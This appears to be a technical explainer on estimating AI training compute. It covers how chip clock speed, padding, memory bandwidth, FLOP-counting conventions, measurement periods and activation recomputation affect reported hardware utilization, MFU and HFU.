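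If a developer reports the achieved TFLOP/s per chip, an analyst can multiply it by the accelerator-seconds and needs neither P nor U. If the developer reports both the achieved speed and the utilization, dividing the speed by the utilization gives the peak. An H100 run at 400 TFLOP/s and 40% utilization implies a peak of 1,000 TFLOP/s, close to the dense BF16 figure. The same speed at 20% utilization implies 2,000 TFLOP/s, which means the developer used either the FP8 peak or the BF16 peak with sparsity.

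## Why chips do not reach their peak

A chip reaches its peak throughput only if its clock runs at the maximum, its tensor cores are busy in every cycle and every operation they perform is part of the calculation. In training, a chip usually falls short on all three counts, even before any losses from linking it to other chips. The shortfalls multiply:

U = (actual clock / maximum clock) × (share of cycles with busy tensor cores) × (useful operations / operations performed)

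Pedersen and colleagues read the first two terms from counters built into Nvidia's GPUs and use the third to correct for operations wasted on padding. Suppose an H100 runs at 74% of its maximum clock, its tensor cores are busy in 60% of cycles, and padding adds 3% to the operations. Utilization is then 0.74 × 0.60 / 1.03, or 43%. This falls within the 30% to 50% range Epoch AI considers typical for large runs, although nothing in this example is broken or badly configured.

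### Power limits the clock

The H100's peak of 989 TFLOP/s assumes a tensor-core clock of 1,830 MHz. Pedersen and colleagues kept an H100 multiplying 16,384 × 16,384 matrices in BF16 and sampled its clock a thousand times per second. The clock ranged from about 1,201 to 1,558 MHz and averaged 1,352 MHz, or 74% of the maximum. At that average, the chip's limit is:

132 × 4,096 × 1,352 × 10⁶ = 731 × 10¹² FLOP/s, or 731 TFLOP/s

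A chip lowers its clock frequency to stay within its power and temperature limits. The power it uses to switch its circuits is roughly proportional to a × V² × f, where a is the share of circuits that switch in each cycle, V is the voltage and f is the clock frequency. A faster clock usually needs a higher voltage, so power rises faster than speed. Large matrix multiplications keep most of the arithmetic circuits switching, and an H100 SXM can't sustain its top clock under that load. AMD warns in *System Speed-of-Light*, part of its profiler documentation, that the theoretical maximums assume the highest clock, which may be unrealistic for some workloads.

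A chip's power use depends on how many of its circuits switch, so its speed also depends on the numbers in the matrices. *Strangely, Matrix Multiplications on GPUs Run Faster When Given "Predictable" Data!* (He, 2024) reports that multiplying two 8,192 × 8,192 matrices ran at 258 TFLOP/s in PyTorch, a common machine-learning framework, and at 288 TFLOP/s in an Nvidia library's test tool. The tool had filled its matrices with more predictable numbers, so fewer circuits switched from one cycle to the next, which left more power for the clock. *Input-Dependent Power Usage in GPUs* (Gregersen, Patel and Choukse) measured power directly and found that it changed notably with the values in the matrices, even when their size stayed the same. A benchmark that multiplies zeros or other simple values can therefore show a speed that the chip won't reach in training.

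Clock speed also matters in full training runs. In *Chopper*, Kurzynski, Aga and Wu (2025) trained Llama 3 8B, a Meta language model, on a server with eight AMD MI300X GPUs. For each type of operation, they calculated how much each source of delay added to the time the operation would take at peak speed. The largest delay came from running below the maximum clock speed, particularly for matrix multiplications. Idle matrix cores (AMD's equivalent of tensor cores) and interference from data moving between the GPUs added less.

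Kurzynski and colleagues also compared two versions of the PyTorch software that splits a model across GPUs. With the newer version, the average GPU clock was 20% to 25% higher at almost the same power. They suspect that the newer version's more predictable use of memory makes the memory's power draw steadier, which leaves more power for the processor. Two developers could therefore train the same model on the same chips and have noticeably different utilization because they use different versions of this software.

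### Padding

Software divides a large matrix multiplication into rectangular tiles of fixed size. If the matrix doesn't fill the last row or column of tiles, the software fills the gap with zeros, and the chip multiplies the zeros like any other numbers.

Multiplying an M × K matrix by a K × N matrix takes 2MNK useful operations. If the tile dimensions are T_M, T_N and T_K, the chip performs:

2 × (⌈M/T_M⌉ × T_M) × (⌈N/T_N⌉ × T_N) × (⌈K/T_K⌉ × T_K)

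The brackets ⌈ ⌉ mean rounding up to a whole number. Suppose all three tile dimensions are 128. Matrices of 1,024 × 1,024 divide into exactly eight tiles in each direction and need no padding. Matrices of 1,025 × 1,025 need nine, so the chip works as if they were 1,152 × 1,152 and performs 42% more operations than necessary. For matrices of 4,097 × 4,097, which also go one past a tile boundary, the extra work is only about 10%.

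Pedersen and colleagues counted the operations that H100 and GB200 GPUs performed when multiplying square matrices of many sizes, in formats from TF32 to FP4, and compared the counts with the theoretical number, 2MNK.

| Size of each side | Average extra operations | Largest measured |
|---|---|---|
| 4,096 or more, in multiples of 128 | 2–3% | about 9% |
| 4,096 or more, random sizes | about 5% | about 12% |
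| Under 512 | – | more than 50% |

Some padding remains even when the sides are multiples of 128. Nvidia's software chooses among many tile sizes, and newer versions group the tiles into clusters. If the number of tiles doesn't divide evenly into clusters, the software adds whole tiles of padding.

Large language models mostly avoid heavy padding because their designers choose dimensions that suit the hardware. Two of Llama 3 8B's main dimensions, 4,096 and 14,336, are multiples of 128. Kurzynski and colleagues broke down its training and detected padding in only one operation, and only at the smallest batch size. For a model like this, padding probably changes utilization by a few percent at most, much less than clock speed does.

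### Waiting for data

The tensor cores can't multiply numbers until the chip has fetched them from memory. An H100 SXM can move about 3.3 × 10¹² bytes per second to and from its main memory, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware*. Dividing the peak of 989 × 10¹² FLOP/s by that bandwidth gives about 300 operations per byte. If the chip does fewer operations than that for each byte it moves, the tensor cores are idle part of the time.

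Engineers describe this limit with the roofline model:

Attainable FLOP/s = the smaller of P and I × B

P is the peak throughput, B is the memory bandwidth in bytes per second, and I is the arithmetic intensity, the number of operations per byte moved. On a graph of attainable speed against intensity, the line slopes upward and then flattens, like a roof.

AMD (2022) uses the example of adding a constant to every number in a list. Each 32-bit number takes one operation, but the chip has to read 4 bytes and write 4 bytes, so the intensity is 1/8 operation per byte. Matrix multiplication has a much higher intensity because the chip uses each number many times. Multiplying two N × N matrices takes 2N³ operations. In a 16-bit format, reading both matrices and writing the result moves at least 6N² bytes, so the intensity is at most N/3 operations per byte.

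On an H100, the limits are:

| Operation | FLOP per byte | Limit set by memory | Highest possible share of 16-bit peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding a constant to 32-bit numbers | 0.125 | 0.4 TFLOP/s | 0.04% |
| Multiplying a large 16-bit matrix by one vector | 1 | 3.3 TFLOP/s | 0.3% |
| Multiplying two 512 × 512 matrices | 171 | 563 TFLOP/s | 57% |
| Multiplying two 8,192 × 8,192 matrices | 2,731 | 9,011 TFLOP/s | 100% |

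Memory stops being the limit when the matrices are about 900 × 900 or larger. These figures are best cases because they assume the chip moves each number only once. AMD also bases both the memory and compute limits in its roofline on measured speeds instead of specifications, which lowers them further.

The matrix multiplications in a large language model are usually big enough to clear this threshold. The steps between them, such as activation functions, normalization and softmax (which turns scores into proportions), fall below it because they do only a few operations on each number, so their speed depends mainly on memory. They add almost nothing to the operation count but can take a large part of the time.

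*Data Movement Is All You Need*, a 2021 study of BERT, an early transformer language model, found that matrix multiplications made up 99.8% of the operations in training but only 61% of the running time (cited in Nvidia, 2026). If the matrix multiplications had run at 80% of the chip's peak, utilization over the whole run would have been only about 49%, because the other 0.2% of operations took 39% of the time.

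Developers can recover some of this time by combining steps, so that the chip doesn't send intermediate results to main memory and fetch them again. FlashAttention does this for attention by working on small blocks that fit in the chip's faster internal memory. Kurzynski and colleagues used it in their Llama 3 8B test, but ordinary matrix multiplications still took only about 60% of the time in the forward and backward passes. This figure isn't directly comparable with BERT's 61% because it excludes the matrix multiplications inside attention. Their setup didn't use the more advanced methods of combining steps, so a well-tuned run could do better.

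A chip can also sit idle between operations. In the same test, processing one text at a time gave about 30% lower throughput than processing two or four. The gaps between operations were about the same length at every batch size, so they took up a larger share of the time with single texts, where each operation was shorter. One part of the attention code was also poorly optimized for single texts.

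A utilization figure doesn't show which of these problems caused the loss. As Nvidia points out, a low value could come from memory-bound steps, communication or idle time.

### How fast chips run in practice

Achievable throughput is the highest speed a chip sustains on large matrix multiplications. It reflects the lower clock speed and the quality of the vendor's software, but leaves out most of the slow steps between multiplications.

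*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) uses 794.5 TFLOP/s for the H100, a figure from Stas Bekman's *Machine Learning Engineering Open Book*. Bekman's test tries many combinations of matrix sizes and keeps the fastest result. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) cites independent tests in which AMD's MI300X reached about 620 TFLOP/s, less than half of its advertised peak.

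| Chip | Measured 16-bit speed | Peak | Share of peak | Type of test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 258 TFLOP/s | 312 | 83% | One matrix size, in PyTorch (He) |
| H100 SXM | 794.5 TFLOP/s | 989 | 80% | Best of many matrix sizes (Bekman) |
| GB200, one GPU | about 1,375 TFLOP/s | 2,500 | 55% | Repeated multiplication for 50 minutes (Pedersen and colleagues) |
| MI300X | about 620 TFLOP/s | 1,307 | 47% | Independent tests |

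The GB200 speed is calculated from the utilization of about 55% that Pedersen and colleagues measured with hardware counters. That utilization includes operations on padding, so the useful speed was slightly lower.

Differences between the tests account for some of the spread. An H100 needs an average clock of at least 1,470 MHz to reach 794.5 TFLOP/s. The H100 that Pedersen and colleagues tested averaged 1,352 MHz, which limits it to 731 TFLOP/s, 8% below Bekman's figure. Searching for the best matrix size also favours a high result. *gpu_benchmark*, by the developer mag-, includes a variant of Bekman's test that reports the median of 100 repetitions instead of the maximum. It also clears one of the chip's internal memories between repetitions so that leftover data can't speed up the next one.

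AMD now uses separate names for some of these quantities. *Posts by Evan Masters*, on the company's engineering blog, distinguishes the theoretical peak from "Max-Achievable FLOPs", the highest speed the chip sustains across a range of matrix sizes. In October 2026 AMD added "Typical Attained FLOPs", an average over a fixed set of representative multiplications, weighted by the number of operations in each. Because AMD chooses the set before the test, the result can't depend on finding one unusually fast size. This average is probably closer to the speed a chip would reach in a training run, though it still measures only matrix multiplication.

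The software that runs a multiplication can slow a chip as much as a reduced clock speed can. *Capability Gain from ISA to Shared Execution on AMD MI300A and MI250X* (2026) measured the MI300A, a related AMD chip that combines a CPU and a GPU. Bare 16-bit matrix instructions ran at 769 to 822 TFLOP/s, while complete multiplications through AMD's software library reached 565 TFLOP/s, about 70% as much. The ratio was similar for 8-bit arithmetic, at 1,520 to 1,596 TFLOP/s for bare instructions and 1,080 TFLOP/s through the library. A benchmark that solves a large system of equations was slower still, reaching 61% of the measured 16-bit speed of another AMD library.

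These results also explain why some published tests come close to peak speed. Pandey (2026), in *Occupancy Math on the AMD MI355X (CDNA4)*, kept the matrix cores of a newer AMD chip at about 97% of peak in an 8-bit test. The test repeated matrix instructions and avoided most of the data movement that a full multiplication requires, so it is good evidence about the matrix cores but a poor guide to the speed of a training run.

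### Dividing by achievable throughput

No real workload reaches a chip's advertised peak, so some engineers prefer to divide a run's speed by achievable throughput instead. O'Brien and colleagues calculated utilization both ways for the 6.9-billion-parameter language models they trained on 128 H100s. Their GPUs averaged 558 TFLOP/s, which is 56% of the H100's peak and 70% of Bekman's figure for achievable throughput.

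The 70% figure is more useful for someone trying to speed up the training. The run was 431 TFLOP/s below the peak, but even the fastest matrix multiplication Bekman found fell about 195 TFLOP/s short. The engineers could realistically recover only part of the remaining 236.

Either percentage works for a compute estimate if the analyst multiplies it by the matching speed, as with number formats. Multiplying 70% by the specification-sheet peak gives 692 TFLOP/s, which makes the compute estimate 24% too high.

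Achievable throughput is also a less stable reference than peak throughput. The same run would have a utilization of 76% against 731 TFLOP/s, the limit at the clock speed Pedersen and colleagues measured. A better software library could raise the achievable speed and so lower the percentage for a run that finished a year earlier. The peak may be unrealistic, but it is the better denominator for reported utilization because the vendor publishes it and it doesn't depend on who ran the test. Ideally, a report would also give the achieved TFLOP/s.

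The *Deep Ignorance* run also shows that the numerator can matter as much as the denominator. Each model trained on 550 billion tokens in about 15,632 GPU-hours. The count from parameters and tokens gives:

- 6 × 6.9 × 10⁹ × 550 × 10⁹ = 2.28 × 10²² FLOP
- 2.28 × 10²² FLOP / (15,632 × 3,600 seconds) = 405 × 10¹² FLOP/s per GPU

Counting 6 FLOP per parameter per token gives 405 TFLOP/s, well below the reported 558. Activation recomputation probably explains most of the gap, since the training settings list "checkpointing", another name for it, as enabled. With this technique, the chip discards intermediate results to save memory and calculates them again during the backward pass. If it repeats the whole forward pass, it performs 8 FLOP per parameter per token, which would raise the calculated speed to 540 TFLOP/s. Attention operations, which the simple count omits, could account for the rest.

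So the 558 TFLOP/s probably includes repeated work, although O'Brien and colleagues call the resulting percentage model FLOPs utilization, which should exclude it. Without the repeated work, the run reached about 41% of peak, or 51% of achievable throughput. Multiplying the GPU-hours by 558 TFLOP/s gives 3.1 × 10²² FLOP, 38% more than the count from parameters and tokens.

### Applying one chip's utilization to another

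Achievable throughput is more helpful when a developer hasn't reported utilization and the analyst has to use a figure from other runs. Most of the measurements above come from Nvidia chips, and a utilization percentage that is reasonable for those chips can be much too high for AMD chips.

Suppose an analyst finds that H100 training runs typically reach 40% of peak, and uses that figure to estimate the compute of a run on MI300Xs. On an H100, 40% of peak is about half of the achievable speed (396 out of 794.5 TFLOP/s). On an MI300X, it is 523 TFLOP/s, or 84% of the 620 TFLOP/s measured in independent tests. Few training runs would get that close to the speed of pure matrix multiplication, so the estimate would probably be too high.

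If the MI300X run instead reached the same share of achievable throughput as the H100 runs, its utilization would be about 24%:

| Assumption | Utilization | Compute for 1 million MI300X-hours |
|---|---|---|
| Same share of peak as on the H100 | 40% | 1.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| Same share of achievable throughput as on the H100 | 24% | 1.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP |

The first estimate is 1.7 times the second. This difference is within the factor of three that Epoch AI allows when utilization is the only assumed value, but the error would go in the same direction for every model trained on the chip. It would overstate the compute used by developers with AMD hardware relative to those with Nvidia's.

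Even the lower estimate could be too high. *Introducing Milabench* (2024) compared the H100 and the MI300X on a synthetic 16-bit test and on training real models. The chips were about equal on the synthetic test, but the H100 was faster when training BERT and an image model in low precision. The MI300X apparently lost more speed in the steps that a matrix multiplication test leaves out.

The size of the error also depends on the software. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* attributes the MI300X's low measured speed mainly to AMD's less mature software, while Kurzynski and colleagues found that clock speed was the largest cause of lost time in training. The two explanations overlap, since changing only the software raised the clock speed by 20% to 25%. As AMD's software improves, a correction based on 620 TFLOP/s will become too large.

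The same problem can arise between generations from one vendor. In the long-running tests by Pedersen and colleagues, the H100's average clock limited it to 74% of peak, while the GB200 ran at about 55%. If training on both chips reached the same share of those speeds, 40% utilization on an H100 would correspond to about 30% on a GB200. An analyst who assumed 40% for the GB200 would overestimate the run's training compute by about a third.

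## Model FLOPs utilization

One of the most common ways to report the utilization of a training run is model FLOPs utilization (MFU), which Google introduced in its 2022 paper on PaLM. Google's *Benchmarking FLOPs utilization on TPU v4* defines it as a ratio of two training speeds:

MFU = observed tokens per second / tokens per second possible at peak

Model FLOPs utilization (MFU) is the observed training speed divided by the speed the system would reach if its chips always ran at peak throughput and performed only the operations that the model's forward and backward passes require. For a given model on given chips, MFU is therefore proportional to training speed. Activation recomputation lowers MFU because it takes time but its operations are not counted.

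### From tokens per second to a percentage

The highest possible number of tokens per second is the peak throughput divided by the number of operations each token needs. *Efficient Parallelization Layouts for Large-Scale Distributed Model Training* (2023) gives the PaLM paper's formula for a standard transformer:

R = P / (6N + 12LHQT)

R is the maximum number of tokens per second and P is the peak throughput. N is the number of parameters, L the number of layers, H the number of attention heads per layer, Q the size of each head and T the length of the training sequences in tokens.

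The 6N term is 6 FLOP per parameter. The other term is the attention compute that grows with the length of the text. In each layer, the chip compares a token with T tokens and then combines information from those T tokens. Each step takes 2HQ FLOP per pair of tokens, so the forward pass takes 4HQT FLOP. The backward pass takes twice as much, which brings the total to 12HQT FLOP per layer.

Multiplying both speeds by the FLOP per token turns MFU into a ratio of FLOP/s:

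MFU = (FLOP per token × observed tokens per second) / P

*Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining* (Hu, 2026) gives every input needed to calculate utilization for a Llama model with 8.030 billion parameters, trained in BF16 on GB200 GPUs. Hu excludes the input embedding's 0.525 billion parameters from the calculation. The model has 32 layers, each with 32 attention heads of size 128. The sequences are 8,192 tokens long, and each GPU processed 18,812 tokens per second.

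- 6 × (8.030 − 0.525) × 10⁹ = 45.0 × 10⁹ FLOP per token for the parameters
- 12 × 32 × 32 × 128 × 8,192 = 12.9 × 10⁹ FLOP per token for attention
- (45.0 + 12.9) × 10⁹ × 18,812 = 1,089 × 10¹² FLOP/s
- 1,089 / 2,500 = 43.6%

The original definition gives the same answer. At 2,500 TFLOP/s and 57.9 billion FLOP per token, a GPU could process 43,167 tokens per second, and 18,812 tokens per second is 43.6% of that.

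### Which operations to count

Developers count the operations per token in different ways. The AI developer Reflection published enough detail about its Beam model to show how much each choice matters. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a mixture-of-experts model with 501.3 billion parameters, 23.4 billion of them active for each token. Beam has 52 layers with 48 attention heads of size 128, and Reflection pre-trained it on sequences of 16,384 tokens.

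Reflection reports an MFU of 21% against a peak of 2,250 TFLOP/s per GPU. It counts 6 FLOP per active parameter per token, excludes the input embedding and ignores the part of attention that grows with sequence length. Adding up the model's weight matrices by this rule gives 22.65 billion parameters, or 135.9 billion FLOP per token, so 21% corresponds to about 3,480 tokens per second per GPU. The table below keeps that speed fixed and changes only how FLOP are counted.

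| What the count includes | Billion FLOP per token | MFU |
|---|---|---|
| Reflection's rule | 135.9 | 21.0% |
| Reflection's rule, plus the input embedding | 140.6 | 21.7% |
| Reflection's rule, minus the output projection | 131.2 | 20.3% |
| Reflection's rule, plus attention to the whole sequence in every layer | 198.7 | 30.7% |
| Reflection's rule, plus attention to earlier tokens only | 167.3 | 25.9% |
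| Reflection's rule, plus attention to earlier tokens within each layer's range | 142.8 | 22.1% |
| Reflection's rule, plus attention as Reflection estimates it | 138.7 | 21.4% |
| All parameters except the input embedding, active or not | 3,003 | 464% |

Reasonable FLOP counts differ most in how they treat attention. The PaLM formula counts comparisons of every token with every other token in the sequence. But under causal masking, a language model predicts each token only from the ones before it, so efficient software skips about half of these comparisons. MaxText, an open-source training framework, used to count all of them and now counts half, according to its *Performance metrics* documentation.

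The PaLM formula greatly overestimates Beam's attention operations, even when its attention term is halved. In five of every six layers, each token attends to at most the previous 512 tokens, so the number of attention operations per token hardly depends on sequence length. Reflection also packs several documents into each sequence and blocks attention between them. With both restrictions, it estimates that attention accounts for about 2% of the model's operations, compared with 32% under the PaLM formula.

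Ignoring attention is harder to justify for long sequences and small models. MaxText roughly estimates attention's share of the operations at 10% for 8,000 tokens and 90% for 128,000. The share can also be large for short sequences when the model is small. *ForgeTrain* (2026) counts the operations of a 0.5-billion-parameter model one by one and finds that attention makes up 18.8% of them at 4,096 tokens, even after halving its count for causal masking.

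Reflection reports an MFU of 7.7% for a later stage of Beam's training, which used sequences of 512,000 tokens. This figure again excludes attention. If each sequence were a single document, attention would take more than 150 billion FLOP per token, more than everything else combined, and counting it would raise the MFU to around 17%. The sequences probably contain many shorter documents, so the MFU with attention would be between 7.7% and 17%.

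Whether to count the embeddings matters less. The input embedding is a lookup table, and the chip reads one row of it per token without multiplying anything, which is a good reason to leave it out. The output projection, which turns the model's final numbers into a score for every possible next token, is the same size in Beam but requires a matrix multiplication. Including the input embedding or excluding the output projection changes Beam's MFU by about 3%, or less than one percentage point. The effect is larger in smaller models such as Hu's Llama model, where the input embedding is 6.5% of the parameters.

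Counting all of Beam's parameters instead of only the active ones gives an MFU of 464%, which is obviously wrong because MFU cannot exceed 100%. The same mistake would be harder to spot in a model with four times as many total as active parameters, because a true MFU of 12% would appear as a plausible 48%. *CCL-Bench 1.0* (Ding, Oh and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of training and inference systems, uses active parameters for GPU runs but falls back on the total when the active count is unavailable.

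### Which part of the run to measure

MFU also depends on the period over which the developer measures speed. Training software such as MaxText prints the speed of every step, so a developer could report the MFU of only the fastest steps in a run. That figure would show what the system can do, but it would be too high for a compute estimate.

Most benchmarks measure MFU over a short period of steady running and leave out the start, when software is still compiling and memory use is settling. Hu takes the median over steps 40 to 100. Ding and colleagues ask for at least five steps after five warm-up steps. *ThunderSync* (2026), a study of reinforcement learning (training a model on its own scored attempts), discards the first four of 40 updates and averages the rest. It calculates MFU over the full duration of each update, including any time the training chips spend waiting for new attempts,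 so shorter waits can raise its MFU even if the chips calculate no faster.

For Beam, Reflection reports both a steady-state figure and an average over all the steps it ran. The average is lower because training sped up only gradually after each restart. Neither figure includes the time when training had stopped altogether. A third figure, for the whole period, follows from the 23.8 trillion training tokens and the 21.9 days that pre-training took on 6,144 GPUs:

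- 23.8 × 10¹² tokens × 135.9 × 10⁹ FLOP per token = 3.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP
- 6,144 GPUs × 21.9 days × 86,400 seconds × 2,250 × 10¹² FLOP/s = 2.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP at peak speed
- 3.2 × 10²⁴ / 2.6 × 10²⁵ = 12%

| Period | Beam's MFU |
|---|---|
| Steady running | 21% |
| All steps, including slow ones after restarts | 18% |
| The whole 21.9 days | 12% |

The whole period includes 1.7 days when Reflection used the cluster for other purposes. Without them, the last figure would be 13%.

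MFU has to be measured over the same period as the accelerator-hours in the estimate. For Beam, an analyst who knew only the number of GPUs, the 21.9 days and the headline MFU of 21% would estimate 5.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, 70% more than the model needed for its training tokens. Using the wrong period causes a larger error for Beam than any reasonable choice about attention and embeddings.

### When the count is wrong

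Training frameworks usually calculate MFU automatically, using a formula written for a particular kind of model. If researchers change the model's design without updating the formula, the reported MFU can be badly wrong.

Pedersen and colleagues found two such errors in Megatron-LM, Nvidia's training framework. They examined 608 jobs that a research group ran on H100s over two weeks in 2025, using 8 to 5,888 GPUs. For each job, they compared the MFU from Megatron-LM's operation count with utilization from the chips' built-in counters. The counters use no information about the model, so a mistake in the formula can't affect them.

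One job trained a mixture-of-experts model with 16 billion parameters on 288 GPUs. Megatron-LM reported an MFU of 54.27%, which made the job look like one of the most efficient in the fleet, but the chip counters showed 25.58%. The model reduced each token from 2,048 numbers to 512 before passing it to the experts. Megatron-LM's formula counted the experts' operations at the full width, which made the total operation count about three times too high. With the correct count, the MFU was 18.45%.

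Utilization measured from the counters was still seven percentage points higher than the corrected MFU. Some gap is normal because the counters include padding and repeated operations. Pedersen and colleagues don't say how much of the gap comes from each.

The other error affected hybrid models with 8 billion parameters, which alternated between four types of layer: attention, Mamba (an alternative to attention), ordinary dense layers and mixture-of-experts layers. The version of Megatron-LM used had no formula for this mixture, so it counted every layer as if it contained both attention and a dense layer. It reported an MFU of 24.51%, compared with 15.56% from the counters. After developers corrected the formula, the reported MFU for later runs of a similar model on 1,536 GPUs was 17.8% to 18.0%, less than one percentage point below the counter measurements.

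| Job | Reported MFU | Chip counters | MFU with the correct formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixture-of-experts model, 288 GPUs | 54.27% | 25.58% | 18.45% |
| Hybrid models | 24.51% | 15.56% | 17.8–18.0% (later, similar runs) |

These errors affected 82 of the 608 jobs. Other jobs erred in the opposite direction, so the averages were nearly equal, at 25.1% for MFU and 25.0% for the counters. Even with the 82 jobs excluded, the two measures differed by more than ten percentage points in about a sixth of the remaining jobs.

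For the 288-GPU job, a compute estimate based on the reported utilization of 54.27% would have been 2.9 times too high. That error is nearly as large as the margin Epoch AI allows when it guesses utilization. Outsiders can't read a developer's chip counters, but they can redo the FLOP count themselves if the developer publishes the model's dimensions and the tokens processed per second.

### Comparing MFU between systems

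MaxText lists being "generalizable" across hardware and models as one of MFU's advantages. The argument is that dividing by peak throughput corrects for faster chips and counting operations corrects for larger models, so any remaining difference should reflect how well each system uses its hardware. But two developers' MFU figures are comparable only if they count the same operations, use the same kind of peak throughput and measure over the same kind of period, and in practice any of these can differ.

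A run's MFU depends on how the framework counts attention FLOPs. Hu's Llama run reached 43.6% with a formula that counts attention to the whole sequence. If Hu had halved the attention FLOPs for causal masking, as MaxText does, the same 18,812 tokens per second would have given 38.7%. A reader comparing the two percentages could wrongly conclude that one framework was 13% faster.

The peak can differ even between two runs on H100s. *Context Parallelism for Scalable Million-Token Inference* (2024) describes a version limited to 500 watts, with a BF16 peak of 800 TFLOP/s instead of 989. A run at 400 TFLOP/s would have an MFU of 50% on that version and 40% on the standard one.

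Number formats cause larger differences. Hu also trained the Llama model with 4-bit arithmetic and reached 37,877 tokens per second, but still calculated MFU against the 16-bit peak, which gave 87.7%. Hu notes that MFU calculated this way can exceed 100%. Using the GB200's 4-bit peak of 10,000 TFLOP/s would give 22%, and using the effective peak for the run's mix of formats would give a figure in between.

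*HyperParallel-FSDP* (2026), a study of training on Ascend chips, rules out this problem for two competing systems by calculating the peak each one used from the speed and MFU in its logs. Both used about 353 TFLOP/s.

Differences in the measurement period are harder to detect. *Optimizing Effective Training Time for Large-Scale Recommendation Systems* (2026) points out that a job could have an MFU of 95% on every step but spend only 60% of its total time on new data. Its MFU over the total time would be 57%, lower than that of a job that ran at 60% MFU without interruption. Start-up alone took 34% of a two-and-a-half-hour recommendation job, compared with 0.2% of a three-week language model run.

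Ding and colleagues compare Google's TPU v6e with Nvidia's A100 but calculate MFU differently for each. For the A100, they estimate operations from the number of parameters and divide by the full duration of a step. For the TPU, they add up the operations recorded by the profiler and divide only by the time the chip spent on them, which excludes time spent waiting. When training Llama 3.1 8B, the TPU averaged 50.9% and the A100 4.9%.

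A TPU v6e has about three times the peak throughput of an A100, so with ten times the MFU and the same number of chips, its steps should have been about 30 times shorter. They were only three times shorter. Some of that discrepancy may come from different numbers of chips in the averaged runs, so the effect of the accounting is unclear.

Even when the operations, peak and period all match, a model whose design suits the hardware can have a higher MFU without better chips or training software. Google warns that PaLM's MFU is not directly comparable with that of the other models in its table, because PaLM ran its attention and feedforward layers (the large matrix multiplications that follow attention in a standard transformer) in parallel instead of one after the other.

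## Hardware FLOPs utilization and repeated work

Hardware FLOPs utilization (HFU) counts every operation the chips execute, including those that repeat earlier work:

HFU = operations executed per second / peak operations per second

Hardware FLOPs utilization (HFU) counts repeated operations, while model FLOPs utilization (MFU) leaves them out. The two are equal if a run repeats nothing. Otherwise, HFU can be up to a third higher. Most reports before the PaLM paper used HFU, according to a December 2026 post by Nvidia, so older utilization figures may include repeated operations.

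### How activation recomputation works

The repeated work comes mostly from activation recomputation. During the forward pass, each layer produces intermediate results called activations, which the backward pass needs to calculate how the error depends on that layer's parameters. The backward pass starts at the last layer, so the first layer's activations have to stay in memory until the backward pass has processed all the later layers.

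They take up a lot of space. Korthikanti, Casper and colleagues (2022), in *Reducing Activation Recomputation in Large Transformer Models*, estimate the memory for one layer of a standard transformer, in bytes, as:

s × b × h × (34 + 5as/h)

Here s is the sequence length, b the number of sequences processed at once, h the model's width and a the number of attention heads. OpenAI's GPT-3, a 175-billion-parameter model from 2020, has 96 layers, 96 heads and a width of 12,288. A single sequence of 2,048 tokens therefore needs about 2.9 GB per layer, or 275 GB for the whole model. The larger version of the A100 has 80 GB. Splitting a model across GPUs helps, but with the usual way of splitting, all four models that Korthikanti and colleagues tested still needed more than 80 GB per GPU.

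Activation recomputation, also called gradient checkpointing or rematerialization, saves memory in four steps:

1. During the forward pass, the chip stores the input to each layer and discards the layer's other activations.
2. When the backward pass reaches a layer, the chip runs that layer's forward pass again from the stored input.
3. The chip uses the restored activations to do the layer's backward pass.
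4. It discards them and moves on to the previous layer.

For GPT-3, the stored inputs take about 4.8 GB across all 96 layers, and the layer the chip is recomputing takes another 2.9 GB. A developer can instead store only the input to each group of layers. The chip repeats the forward pass once either way, so the number of stored inputs affects memory but not training speed, as *Efficient Large-Scale Language Model Training on GPU Clusters Using Megatron-LM* (2021) explains.

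### The 4/3 ratio

Without recomputation, training takes 2 FLOP per parameter per token for the forward pass and 4 for the backward pass. Repeating the whole forward pass adds another 2:

HFU / MFU = (2 + 2 + 4) / (2 + 4) = 8/6 = 4/3

MFU and HFU use the same time and peak throughput, so these cancel out in the ratio between them. Long sequences don't change the ratio, because the backward pass through attention also takes twice as many operations as the forward pass. Since HFU can't exceed 100%, a run that repeats the whole forward pass can't have an MFU above 75%.

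If the chips repeat only a share r of the forward pass's operations, the relationship is:

HFU = MFU × (1 + r/3)

Google used the 4/3 ratio to compare PaLM with Nvidia's published benchmarks for Megatron-LM, which counted recomputation. Multiplying Nvidia's utilization figures of about 43% to 52% by 0.75 gave an MFU of 32% to 39%.

PaLM has a smaller ratio of HFU to MFU. Narang and Chowdhery (2022), in *Pathways Language Model (PaLM)*, announced an HFU of 57.8%, then the highest for a language model of its size, and the PaLM paper gives an MFU of 46.2% for the same run. The ratio is 1.25, which makes r about 0.75, so the chips probably repeated about three quarters of the forward pass's operations and kept the results of the rest. Dividing 57.8% by 4/3 would give an MFU of 43.4%, which is 6% too low.

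### Selective recomputation

Some activations take much less computation to recompute than others. In the GPT-3 example, the two terms in the memory formula are 34 and 80. The 80 comes from the part of attention that compares pairs of tokens, which produces many numbers with few operations each. Korthikanti and colleagues recompute only this part and store the other activations. This saves 70% of the activation memory for GPT-3 and 65% for MT-NLG, a 530-billion-parameter model with a larger width.

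"Reducing Activation Recomputation in Large Transformer Models" puts the extra operations at 2.7% for GPT-3 and 1.6% for MT-NLG. These percentages appear to be three times too high. The paper's appendix lists 4bs²h repeated operations per layer, but its formula for the total adds 12bs²h. Using 4bs²h gives 0.9% for GPT-3 and 0.5% for MT-NLG.

Korthikanti and colleagues also timed a single layer of a 22-billion-parameter model on A100s:

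| Method | Forward pass | Backward pass, with any recomputation | Extra time |
|---|---|---|---|
| No recomputation | 7.7 ms | 11.9 ms | – |
| Full recomputation | 7.7 ms | 19.5 ms | 39% |
| Selective recomputation | 7.7 ms | 13.2 ms | 7% |
| Selective recomputation and sequence parallelism | 7.2 ms | 13.1 ms | 4% |

Sequence parallelism divides some steps among GPUs that would otherwise each do the same work. Full recomputation increased the running time by 39%, more than the 33% expected from the operation count, because the backward pass without recomputation took less than twice as long as the forward pass. The software had overlapped some of the backward pass's communication with its calculations.

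Recomputation can take even less compute. *The Falcon Series of Open Language Models* (2023) reports that repeating only the activation functions and normalization steps halved the memory needed for each layer without slowing training. This would also barely change HFU, since HFU calculations usually count only matrix multiplications.

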